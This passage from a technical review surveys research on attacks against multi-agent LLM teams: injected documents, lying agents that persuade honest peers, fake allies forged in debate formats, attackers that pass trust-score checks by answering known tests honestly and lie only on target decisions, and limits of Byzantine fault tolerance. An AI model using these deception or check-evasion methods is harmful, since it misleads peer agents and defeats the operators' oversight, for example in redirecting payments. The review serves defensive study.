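With single entry, Pai also measured conformity directly by counting how often the two agents with clean documents adopted the position of the agent that had read the injection. They never did on Llama, but did 28.2% of the time on Gemini.

The clean agents showed some conformity on Gemini, where debate helped, but none on Llama, where it did harm. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Pai argues that Gemini's majority vote made up for the conformity. That could explain why Gemini's team did well, but not why Llama's team did badly without any conformity.

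If neither clean agent changes its mind, the agent with the injection loses the vote two to one, so Llama's amplification is very unlikely to have come from votes under single entry. It could have come from the judge model's decisions on open-ended questions, or from debates with shared entry. Pai describes both as part of the experiment but doesn't give separate amplification factors for them, and later leaves shared entry to future work.

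The interpretation of Gemini's figures also depends on whether entry was single or shared. Under single entry, with one agent in three reading the injection, dilution alone would give a factor of about 0.33, and a vote without discussion would give zero, so factors of 0.76 and 0.63 would mean debate had spread the attack. Under shared entry, the same factors would be good evidence of resistance. Three agents that each independently followed a disguised injection 65.9% of the time would produce a majority for the attacker in 73% of votes, far more than the 41% that follows from Pai's figures.

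The zero on Llama doesn't rule out conformity either. A single Llama agent followed only 11.8% of the disguised injections, so the first agent would have had the attacker's answer to pass on in about five of the 45 tasks. The clean agents could also check that answer against a document that didn't support it. Under shared entry, an agent that first resisted the injected claim might accept it when a peer repeated it, because the claim also appeared in the agent's own copy. Comparing the agents' votes before and after a debate with shared entry would show whether this happens.

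### Is there a capability threshold?

Even complete figures for two models could not establish a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash differ in developer, size and training, and any of these differences could have affected the result. A simple threshold also fits poorly with the MADBench results, where teams built on one model absorbed some attacks and amplified others.

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, based on debates in which two agents shared a model and the third ran on another. When the third agent had orders to defend a wrong answer, its influence depended on how much better its model was at the task than the other two agents' model. If its model was better, the others abandoned correct answers after one round 10.2 percentage points more often, on average, than in an honest debate among three agents on their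 own model. If its model was worse, the increase was only 0.4 points. One liar should therefore do little harm in a team of three identical agents, however weak or strong their shared model is. Most of these debates were about mathematics, though, where an agent can check a peer's working more easily than it can check an analyst's opinion.

No one seems to have repeated Pai's debate experiment with models released in 2026. Liu and colleagues found lower rates with GPT-6 Astra, but they studied colluding agents and had no single-agent baseline. Tests of single agents show that disguise still helps the attacker. In Pai's follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, never followed an open command but followed 14.4% of the disguised injections. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) tested injections that resembled notes about a document's source and disclosure policy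 and contained no commands. These injections raised the disclosure rates of two DeepSeek V4 models by 20.5 and 29.8 percentage points.

Real documents may be harder to defend than the ones Pai invented. For *PARSE*, Pai built 122 tasks on excerpts from company filings, federal regulations, medical abstracts and similar sources, though a language model wrote the questions and the injections. Haiku 4.5 followed 25.4% of the disguised injections. In one defense, a model rewrites each document in neutral language before the agent reads it. This cut Haiku's rate from 14.4% to 4.4% on the invented documents, but only from 25.4% to 24.6% on the real excerpts, where it also lowered the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 91.8% to 82.8%.

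Pai gives an example in which a passage from a company's annual report broke down a $116.9 million rise in sales into organic growth and acquisitions, but the rewritten version mentioned only "substantial revenue growth" from both. Agents in a debate also restate what they have read. If one summarises a document this way for peers that haven't opened it, the summary may keep the attacker's conclusion and drop the figures that would contradict it.

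## One persuasive agent among honest debaters

A compromised agent can mislead its peers without sending them anything that looks like a command. It can argue for the attacker's answer, state it confidently and make it seem that other agents already agree. In the accounts department, the agent that read the hidden text might tell the other four that the lift company has changed banks, cite a notice that doesn't exist and dismiss the old account number as out of date. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in these messages.

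### One liar in a team of three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this kind of attack. Three agents built on the same model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own twice, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers told one of the three to defend a particular wrong answer and reminded it after every round.

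One question was why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents began with the correct answer, that some built-in functions don't check the length of text. The liar argued that the problem was a missing check on external memory. One honest agent then switched to the liar's answer, calling it "a more encompassing answer", which gave the liar a majority.

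With a lying agent in the team, accuracy was between 10% and almost 40% lower than in an honest debate. Persuasion may not explain all of this, because the lying agent also takes up one of the three votes. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time and the agents' mistakes are independent. Three honest agents then produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If a lying agent replaces one of them, both of the others must be right, which happens 64% of the time. Accuracy falls by about 26 points even though no agent has changed its answer. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so losing a vote would usually reduce accuracy by less than this.

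The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion, since the liar voted in every round. The table gives the range across the four sets of questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in the team's accuracy | Change in the share of peers agreeing with the liar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 to −20 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25 to −12 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23 to −9 | +18 to +30 |
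| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 to −9 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

GPT-4o was the exception. Its honest agents moved away from the liar on all four sets of questions. But the same model played the liar, so it may have been hard to persuade, bad at persuading, or both.

Amayuelas and colleagues then tried to make the liar more convincing on the questions about misconceptions by having it draft several arguments and another model choose the most persuasive. The debating team's loss of accuracy grew from 26 to 32 points with GPT-3.5, and with GPT-4o, a gain of about 3 points became a loss of 5. However, the share of GPT-3.5 agents agreeing with the liar rose by 30 points, compared with 40 before.

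Even in debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the right one. Larger teams of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar amount. Warning the honest agents that a peer might be trying to mislead them helped some models but not others.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report results very similar to those of Amayuelas and colleagues. A single persuasive agent lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, rounds or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Selecting the best of several arguments could strengthen the attack, as could giving the persuasive agent retrieved documents, even poor ones. The accuracy range and the tests match so closely that the two studies shouldn't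 count as independent confirmation of each other.

A deceptive agent can also do damage without a debate. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* tested a mixture of agents with six agents in three layers, where each layer builds on the previous layer's answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a system's answers to a reference model's, one deceptive agent cut the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, which cancelled all the benefit of using multiple agents. On a reading-comprehension test, accuracy fell by 48.5%. Defences partly inspired by the procedure for electing the Doge of Venice, which limited any one party's influence, recovered most of the loss.

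### Invented allies and borrowed authority

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, express an agent's tendency to conform as a formula. The probability that an agent gives a particular answer is proportional to

P × e^(βS)

where P is the probability that the agent would give this answer on its own, S measures how far the peers' messages support it, and β measures how strongly the agent conforms. If β is zero, the agent ignores its peers' agreement.

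Suppose an agent working alone favours the right answer by four to one, and each peer supporting the wrong answer doubles the odds that the agent chooses it. Two such peers bring the agent to even odds, and a third makes the wrong answer more likely. Invented peers have the same effect if the agent counts them.

Cui and Du (2025) built an attack, *MAD-SPEAR*, that exploits this weakness. They placed an injection in the data that one of four agents was reading. The compromised agent then ignored its peers and copied the format the debate software uses to present separate agents' replies, so that its single message looked like several agents had each reached the same wrong answer. In the experiments, it invented two agents, gave their answers a high confidence rating and described them as especially authoritative.

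The attack lowered the team's accuracy from 100% to 26.67% on one set of mathematics problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. Across two sets of mathematics problems, the team got an average of 56.66% of answers wrong, compared with 6.67% under an older attack designed to trap an agent in a loop. The accuracies on single sets are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each set had only about 15 questions. The 56.66% average would then mean 17 wrong answers out of 30.

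The older attack was also a weak baseline. Agents produced an average of 26,959 tokens under it and 26,947 with no attack, so it probably had little effect on the agent it targeted. MAD-SPEAR raised the average to about 85,100, as honest agents repeatedly checked their answers against the false ones. Even a team that reached the right answer would have produced many of those extra tokens.

Losing a good team member may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The team also used an ordinary model, moonshot-v1-32k. Four agents built on the ordinary model alone averaged about 60% on the mathematics problems, while the mixed team averaged 93%. Compromising the DeepSeek agent therefore also removed the team's strongest agent at mathematics. When Cui and Du attacked a team built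 entirely on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, its accuracy on the logical fallacies fell from 94% to 78%. That loss was smaller, but it is clearer evidence that the false answers themselves did harm, because all the agents used the same model.

The attack was no weaker when one agent in six was compromised instead of one in four. More honest agents normally dilute a liar's influence, but an attacker that can invent allies can invent more of them as the team grows. The invented agents cannot vote, because the software that counts the answers tracks how many agents there are, so they affect the result only if honest agents believe they are real.

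The confidence rating and the claim to authority may have decided the outcome of the attack, because the compromised agent and the two it invented only equal the three honest agents under the formula that Cui and Du use. Other research suggests that such signals influence language models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that, when judging arguments, models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to words that matched the topic, and less to novelty and emotional appeal. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes earlier work by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models were more likely to accept a claim, even a false one, if its source professed to be an expert.

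An honest agent can also have this effect. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest agents on different models debated what was wrong with a plant in a photograph. The Grok 4.20 agent revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet the Qwen-VL agent cited Grok's reasoning as grounds for changing a verdict 324 times, and the GPT-4.1 agent did so 122 times.

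### How far one stubborn agent can pull the others

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such debates with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to study how people in a group influence each other's opinions. Each agent has a belief between 0 and 1, here the probability it gives to the attacker's answer. After every round, its new belief is

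g × first view + (1 − g) × [a × current belief + (1 − a) × weighted average of peers' beliefs]

The number g measures how firmly the agent is anchored to the view it held before the debate. The number a measures how slowly it moves away from its current belief, and the weights represent how much it trusts each peer. An older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot has no anchor, which is equivalent to setting g to zero.

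Take a team of three in which the compromised agent always stays at 1. The two honest agents start at 0, meaning that they are certain the attacker is wrong. To keep the sum simple, set a to zero and let each honest agent trust both of its peers equally. If x is the belief at which the honest agents settle, then

x = (1 − g) × (1 + x) / 2

because the first view contributes nothing and the peers' average is halfway between 1 and x. Solving for x gives (1 − g) / (1 + g).

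| Anchor (g) | After one round | After two | After three | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1/9 |

Without an anchor, the honest agents end up fully convinced of the attacker's answer, because they keep averaging their beliefs while the attacker never changes its own. With an anchor of 0.5, they become less confident in their original answer but still think it twice as likely as the attacker's, so a vote would still pick the right answer. Their belief in the attacker's answer settles above one half, and they switch to it, only if g is below one third.

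The agents' initial certainty also matters. If the same agents, with an anchor of 0.5, initially give the attacker's answer a 30% chance of being right, they settle at about 53% and switch to it. In the accounts department, an agent that has just read the real account number in the supplier register starts near zero and has a reason to stay there. An agent relying on a vague memory of last year's payments may have neither advantage.

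The model also helps explain the conflicting results on larger teams. By the same calculation, n honest agents facing one attacker settle at (1 − g) / (1 + g(n − 1)). At g = 0.5, this is one third for two honest agents, one fifth for four and one tenth for nine. At g = 0, they settle at 1 regardless of their number, although a larger team takes longer to get there. Adding agents helps in the long run only if each has some attachment to its own first answer.

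### The model against real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the mathematical model on teams of agents built on six language models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents debated 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, for ten rounds each. In each round, they reported a probability for every option. The researchers then looked for values of g, a and the trust weights that reproduced these reports.

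The fitted model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. This second test is fairly lenient because opinions usually settled in under ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well. The equation summarises how the agents' stated beliefs move. The agents don't calculate it when they debate, and it leaves out the quality of their arguments.

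The model also predicts where an attacker does the most harm, and the experiments matched its predictions. Abedini and colleagues tested teams of six on questions that every honest agent got right when no attacker was present. They then measured what share of the honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. When all the agents could read one another, the share was 33%. When they communicated only through a central agent, it was 65% with the attacker in the centre and 24% with the attacker at the edge. Agents at the edge of such a network hear only from the centre, so they receive nothing that contradicts a lie from it. An orchestrator that passes messages between agents occupies the same central position.

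Increasing the team from four agents to eight generally lowered the attacker's success, as the model predicts for agents with some anchor. It helped least when the attacker was in the centre. Telling the honest agents to be stubborn and persuasive also helped most models, though the smallest, Ministral 3 14B, remained easy to mislead. However, a stubborn honest agent will also hold on to a wrong answer.

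### How quickly an opinion spreads

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks opinions in larger networks of 18 to 42 agents. The agents discussed policy statements for ten rounds, with either one agent arguing for the statement or two arguing on opposite sides. After each round, the researchers asked every agent the same multiple-choice question and inferred its position from the probabilities its model gave to the possible answers, rather than from what the agent wrote.

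With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved noticeably towards its position over the ten rounds. In the densest network, where agents read many more of their peers, only 22% to 52% did. When a second persuader argued the opposite, opinions ended much closer to the model's answers without discussion. The topics were contestable political statements, so the figures may not carry over to questions with a correct answer.

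In the runs with two persuaders, agents that read a persuader's own post were more likely to shift their opinion by the next round. Posts from other agents repeating the message had a smaller but measurable effect. Agents seldom mentioned that their position had changed, so someone monitoring only their messages could miss the spread of a false belief until an agent acted on it.

None of these experiments tested whether a plain command spreads through the same team faster or slower than an argument. The two might well spread differently, because an agent either carries out a command or doesn't, while in the Friedkin–Johnsen model an argument that fails in the first round can still shift opinions in the second. But agents strongly anchored to their initial opinions do nearly all their shifting in the first round or two, so shortening the debate would do little to protect them.

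### Trust scores that follow an agent's record

If an attacker's influence depends on how much its peers trust it, a system could lower that trust when the attacker gives wrong answers. Abedini and colleagues tried several versions of this idea. In one, each agent first answered ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner already knew. Its trust score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The software printed this score beside each of the agent's messages and told the other agents to follow the most trusted agents rather than a simple majority.

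The scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. Abedini and colleagues then tested an attacker that recognised the warm-up questions and answered them honestly. Finally, they let the system keep updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker persuaded.

| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, attacker honest at first | Later updates, same attacker |
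|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B resisted best when there were no trust scores and worst when the attacker had earned a high score. They followed the instruction to rely on the scores and gave less weight to their own judgement of the answer. Updating the scores undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they had without scores.

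The worst case Abedini and colleagues describe is an attacker that knows which questions are tests. But an attacker that cares about only one kind of decision may not need to know this. An agent in the accounts department could report every amount and due date correctly for months and lie only about a bank account. Random checks on amounts and dates would raise its score. The method also needs questions with known answers, which a company rarely has for the decisions it most wants advice on.

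*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that checks the agents' messages instead of their records. After each round, a model reads every sentence, marks those it judges false and attaches corrections for the other agents. If an agent makes too many suspect claims, the system drops its vote. When several agents lied independently, the defense raised the share of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3.5 teams answered correctly from 32.00% to 76.75%. The checker can correct a false claim about geography from what it learned in training, but it would need access to the supplier register to correct one about a bank account.

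### Telling agents not to conform

FREE-MAD, a system by Cui and colleagues, prompts the agents themselves to resist. The prompt warns each agent that some peers may be hostile, and tells it to compare its reasoning with theirs and change its answer only on clear evidence of a mistake. The system also replaces the final majority vote with a score that covers the whole debate. An answer's score rises when agents give it, keep it or switch to it, and falls when they abandon it, with later rounds counting for less.

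Standard debate reached 54.06% accuracy across eight sets of questions, with one round of debate and no attacker. Adding only the instruction against conforming raised accuracy to 55.73%, adding only the new scoring raised it to 61.41%, and adding both raised it to 64.43%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scoring, which the system used to choose the final answer. On questions of knowledge and logic, the scoring worked better without the instruction, because agents that lacked the relevant knowledge changed their answers more or less at random. On mathematics problems, weaker models sometimes became too rigid to adopt a correct line of reasoning.

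The attack in these experiments cut off messages between some of the agents. Standard debate lost up to 20% of its accuracy, while FREE-MAD lost almost none. That is encouraging for unreliable networks, but the experiments didn't test resistance to a persuasive liar. FREE-MAD's scoring rule could even help a liar, because it counts a change of mind as evidence of a better answer. An honest agent that the liar won over would therefore add to the wrong answer's score.

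Some models may resist conformity without being instructed to. Cui and Du examined how honest agents reasoned under their attack and found that when peers disagreed, reasoning models trusted their own first answers more than ordinary models did, which were more inclined to follow the others. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, this corresponds to a larger g for the reasoning models. Cui and Du give no rates, so this is an observation about how the agents reasoned more than a measured effect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that asking models to judge an argument as an outside observer made all of them harder to persuade.

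### Why the effects vary so much

These results seem hard to reconcile with MADBench, in which at most 3.26% of honest agents with a correct first answer switched to a wrong one. The choice of model explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues used gpt-4o for that test, the same model whose agents moved away from the liar in 2024. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, independent liars succeeded between 21.5% and 94.5% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Newer models were not always more resistant. On common-sense questions, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time against GPT-5 Nano and 80.5% against the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

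The honest agents in MADBench also had documents to consult. In most of the other experiments, the agents had only a question and what they had learned in training, and the common-sense questions had wrong options designed to look plausible. An agent in that position starts less certain and has less evidence to support its answer. This difference may matter more than any other for a company deciding how to divide evidence among its agents.

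The number of rounds probably matters less. MADBench used one round and Abedini and colleagues used ten, but extra rounds made little difference in MADBench, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that they have little effect on agents with a firm anchor. The prompts could matter more. Abedini and colleagues assigned honest agents different degrees of stubbornness and persuasiveness, and the 65%, 33% and 24% are averages that include the weakest setting.

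The studies also measure the attacker's success differently. Cui and Du count every wrong final answer as a success, including mistakes the team might have made anyway. In a majority vote, the liar's own vote lowers accuracy even if the liar persuades nobody, whereas MADBench's orchestrator can disregard that vote. An agent that changes a correct answer to "inconclusive" may or may not count as having switched. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, propose a measure that also accounts for how confident a deceived judge is. This would be useful for a system that asks a person for help when it is unsure.

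Results from newer models are also harder to interpret because these models may refuse to play the liar. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, including an adapted version of the debate by Amayuelas and colleagues. The tests agreed only weakly on which models were most persuasive, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 across the eight reliable tests (1 would mean identical rankings). Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine and last on another. The more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero persuasion. The lower attack rates with newer models in MADBench could therefore be partly due to liars that never seriously tried to persuade.

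## Byzantine fault tolerance and what it needs from language-model agents

Decades before anyone put language models into teams, computer scientists worked out how a group can reach a decision even when some members lie. Their theory gives the number of liars a group can tolerate, and some designers of agent teams now borrow its thresholds and algorithms. Its results are proven, unlike those of the experiments on debate, which conflict. But the proofs depend on assumptions about the participants, and an injected instruction can violate most of those assumptions.

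### One traitor among three generals

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked how processors can agree on a value, such as the time or a sensor reading, when some of them are faulty. If a faulty processor sends the same wrong value to every peer, the others can still agree by applying the same rule to the same set of reports. The problem is harder when a faulty processor sends different values to different peers. Pease and colleagues proved that three processors cannot tolerate even one fault of this kind, though engineers had generally assumed they could.

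*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts the processors as generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat. Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, because the commander is loyal. If the commander is lying, the first lieutenant receives the same messages, so he must still attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must also obey whatever order came directly from the commander. A traitorous commander can therefore tell one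 to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things. Pease and colleagues proved that the problem has no solution even with unlimited rounds of messages.

Adding a fourth general makes the problem solvable. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three reports. A traitorous lieutenant can corrupt only one report, so each loyal lieutenant still has two correct ones. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. When there is no majority, they all use a default, which in the paper is to retreat.

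In general, a group of n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so tolerating two faults takes seven participants. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains this number for networks where messages can arrive late. Two of the seven may never reply, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from five. But the two silent participants may be honest and slow, and two of the five replies may be false. The three honest replies still outnumber the two false ones. With six participants, the group would have to decide after four replies, and two of those could be false, leaving no honest majority.

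Five is also the quorum, the number of votes a decision needs to take effect. Any two sets of five of the seven participants share at least three members, and at least one of those must be honest. Since an honest participant never votes for two conflicting decisions, two such decisions can't both reach a quorum.

By this standard, the five agents in the accounts department can tolerate one Byzantine agent. MADBench tested teams of five with two or three compromised agents, which is outside the bound, yet the teams kept most of their correct answers. This doesn't contradict the theory. Outside the bound, every algorithm has some sequence of lies that can defeat it, but a particular attacker may not find it.

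### Agreement without truth

Such a protocol usually makes three guarantees, which *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines for processes in general. Agreement means that no two correct participants decide on different values. Validity means that correct participants decide only on a value that a correct participant proposed. Termination means that every correct participant eventually decides. It is a form of liveness, the property that a system keeps making progress. In the accounts department, agreement fails if one honest agent settles on $4,200 and another on $42,000, validity fails if the honest agents all settle on a figure that only the compromised agent proposed, and termination fails if they never settle.

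None of these properties requires the agreed value to be true or safe to act on. Suppose an honest agent believes a forged notice about new bank details and proposes the attacker's account. If the others adopt the proposal, all three properties hold, because an honest agent proposed the account, everyone agreed on it and they finished on time.

Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem guarantees only that all processors use the same values. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in missile defence. An email with hidden text is a faulty input device in this sense, and the supplier register is a separate source to check it against. Castro and Liskov note that their protocol would not stop a faulty client from writing garbage to a shared file, although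 access controls can limit the damage. Seven synchronised copies of a payment system would all carry out a fraudulent transfer if the request came from an account with permission to make it.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define one. They argued that, under majority voting, a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. That may be reasonable for generals with similar information and judgement, but it is not for agents deciding whether to pay an invoice, because a near-even split may only mean that a forged invoice fooled about half of them.

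Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in their own protocol, which issues a signed certificate for a decision that at least five agents support. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim. Three said it did and five said it was insufficient. Two Byzantine agents sided with the three, and the protocol's tie-breaking rule settled the five-to-five vote in favour of "support". The honest minority's verdict therefore received a valid certificate, although two Byzantine agents among ten is well within the classical bound. The researchers fixed the flaw by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

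### Where injection breaks the assumptions

The 3f + 1 bound is useful only if someone can say in advance how large f might be. Castro and Liskov assume that participants fail independently. They say that when the faults come from attackers, this requires each machine to run different software and have a different password and administrator, so that breaking into one doesn't help with the next. Agents that share a base model, a prompt and an inbox are far from independent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that Byzantine quorum models count faulty members but don't usually represent weaknesses that the members share.

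Under shared entry, a single email can reach every agent, so the number of faulty agents, f, can equal the total, n. If all seven agents in a team obey the hidden text, no quorum rule helps, because a unanimous vote for the transfer meets any threshold. The formal conditions still hold, but only trivially, because they restrict only honest agents and none remain. Single entry fits the theory better, because the attacker starts with one agent and the designer can plan for that.

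The theory also assumes that correct participants follow the protocol exactly. Castro and Liskov require machines that start in the same state and always produce the same output from the same input. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and an honest agent can misread an invoice even without an attacker. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore count both deliberate attackers and agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers as Byzantine. This makes sense because the other agents can't tell a mistake from a lie, but it means ordinary errors use up some of the faults a team can tolerate.

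Debate also conflicts with the theory because the quorum argument assumes that honest participants do not switch sides after they vote. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority moves from the wrong answer to the right one. On a general-knowledge test, agents built on Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of 100 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 agents changed one. The Llama agents' accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. Debate is meant to let agents revise their answers, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. Ruan and colleagues propose a protocol that waits for agreement to stabilise, but it covers only agents that stop responding, not agents that lie.

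In the classical setting, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it and that a missing message can be detected. If participants can also add unforgeable signatures to their messages, a traitor can no longer misreport what somebody else said, and the generals' problem becomes solvable for any number of traitors. Software can give agents all of these guarantees. For example, signatures would let the debate software reject the invented allies in MAD-SPEAR, provided that it presented a message to the agents as a separate reply only if the message was signed.

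A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender has been compromised. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that authentication between agents prevents impersonation but lets through any well-formed message from a compromised agent.

Checking the content is harder because classical protocols compare values that are either identical or different, while two honest agents rarely explain a decision in the same words. Xu and colleagues converted agents' explanations into points in a mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together, and tested whether an attacker's reasoning would stand out. A tenth of the honest explanations lay at least 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while typical attacks lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians from it. A filter that admitted most honest agents would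 therefore admit most attackers too. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers about twentyfold but did not change the attacks' distance from the centre, so a team that wants to compare answers should ask for specific values, such as an amount and an account number, instead of a paragraph.

The early papers had no reason to discuss the last assumption at length because it is natural for processors. A lie may affect a loyal general's calculation, but it can't turn the general into a traitor. A language model, however, can be compromised by reading a message, so the number of compromised agents can grow while the protocol is running. Chu cites an experiment in which a manipulated image given to one agent spread to more than a million others as agents passed it on.

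Even an injection that spreads slowly can compromise more agents than the protocol tolerates before the protocol finishes. The generals' algorithm needs f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faults, so seven participants with two faults need three rounds. Suppose one agent is compromised at the start and each compromised agent converts one honest peer per round. Two agents are compromised after the first round and four after the second, which is twice what the team can tolerate, with one round left. Tolerating more faults takes more rounds, which gives the injection more opportunities to spread.

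Designers can keep injected instructions from spreading between agents by having the agents vote without debating. The number of compromised agents then can't rise after the agents have read their documents, but they also can't correct one another's mistakes. An injection that reaches several agents through a shared source remains as dangerous as before, because it compromises them before they vote.

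### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement by discussion in about the easiest setting possible. Each honest agent received a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read a summary of the others' proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

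A game counted as a valid consensus if all honest agents held the same number when it stopped and that number was one of their starting numbers. A game that stopped without meeting both conditions counted as an invalid consensus, and one that ran out of time counted as no consensus.

They first ran 600 games without attackers, using two small models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% ended in valid consensus.

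| Games without attackers | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible attackers | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |

A few lines of code could solve this version every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The agents saw all the proposals and had no reason to prefer one number to another, but they had to agree on a rule by talking, and many groups still hadn't after 50 rounds. Larger groups did worse, although in classical theory adding participants lets a system tolerate more faults.

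Qwen3-14B agents reached valid consensus less often and took about twice as long when their prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, even though none were. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make agents more careful. But the size of the effect is less certain than it looks, because in the prompts that Berdoz and colleagues published, the version without the warning assured agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another. A prompt that didn't mention the subject might have produced a result somewhere in between, so the 16-point difference may overstate the effect of the warning alone.

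El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game where four agents earned the most if they all cooperated. In one arrangement, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this, and in every round when the prompt left out both this and the number of players. No attacker was present in either case. The researchers suspect that telling agents they are missing a message leads them to doubt the unseen player's intentions.

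### Why attackers caused stalls

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all built on Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games for each number of attackers. Even one attacker sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Most failed games ran out of time, and few ended with an invalid result.

The stopping rule explains part of this. It counts the votes of all agents, including the attackers, whose prompts included the advice that voting to continue was usually best. If the attackers follow that advice, the honest agents must supply all the votes needed to stop.

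| Attackers | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With four attackers among twelve agents, or three among eleven, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round, so one hold-out blocks the decision. The classical bound requires thirteen participants to tolerate four faults, so four among twelve is just outside it, but three among eleven is within it.

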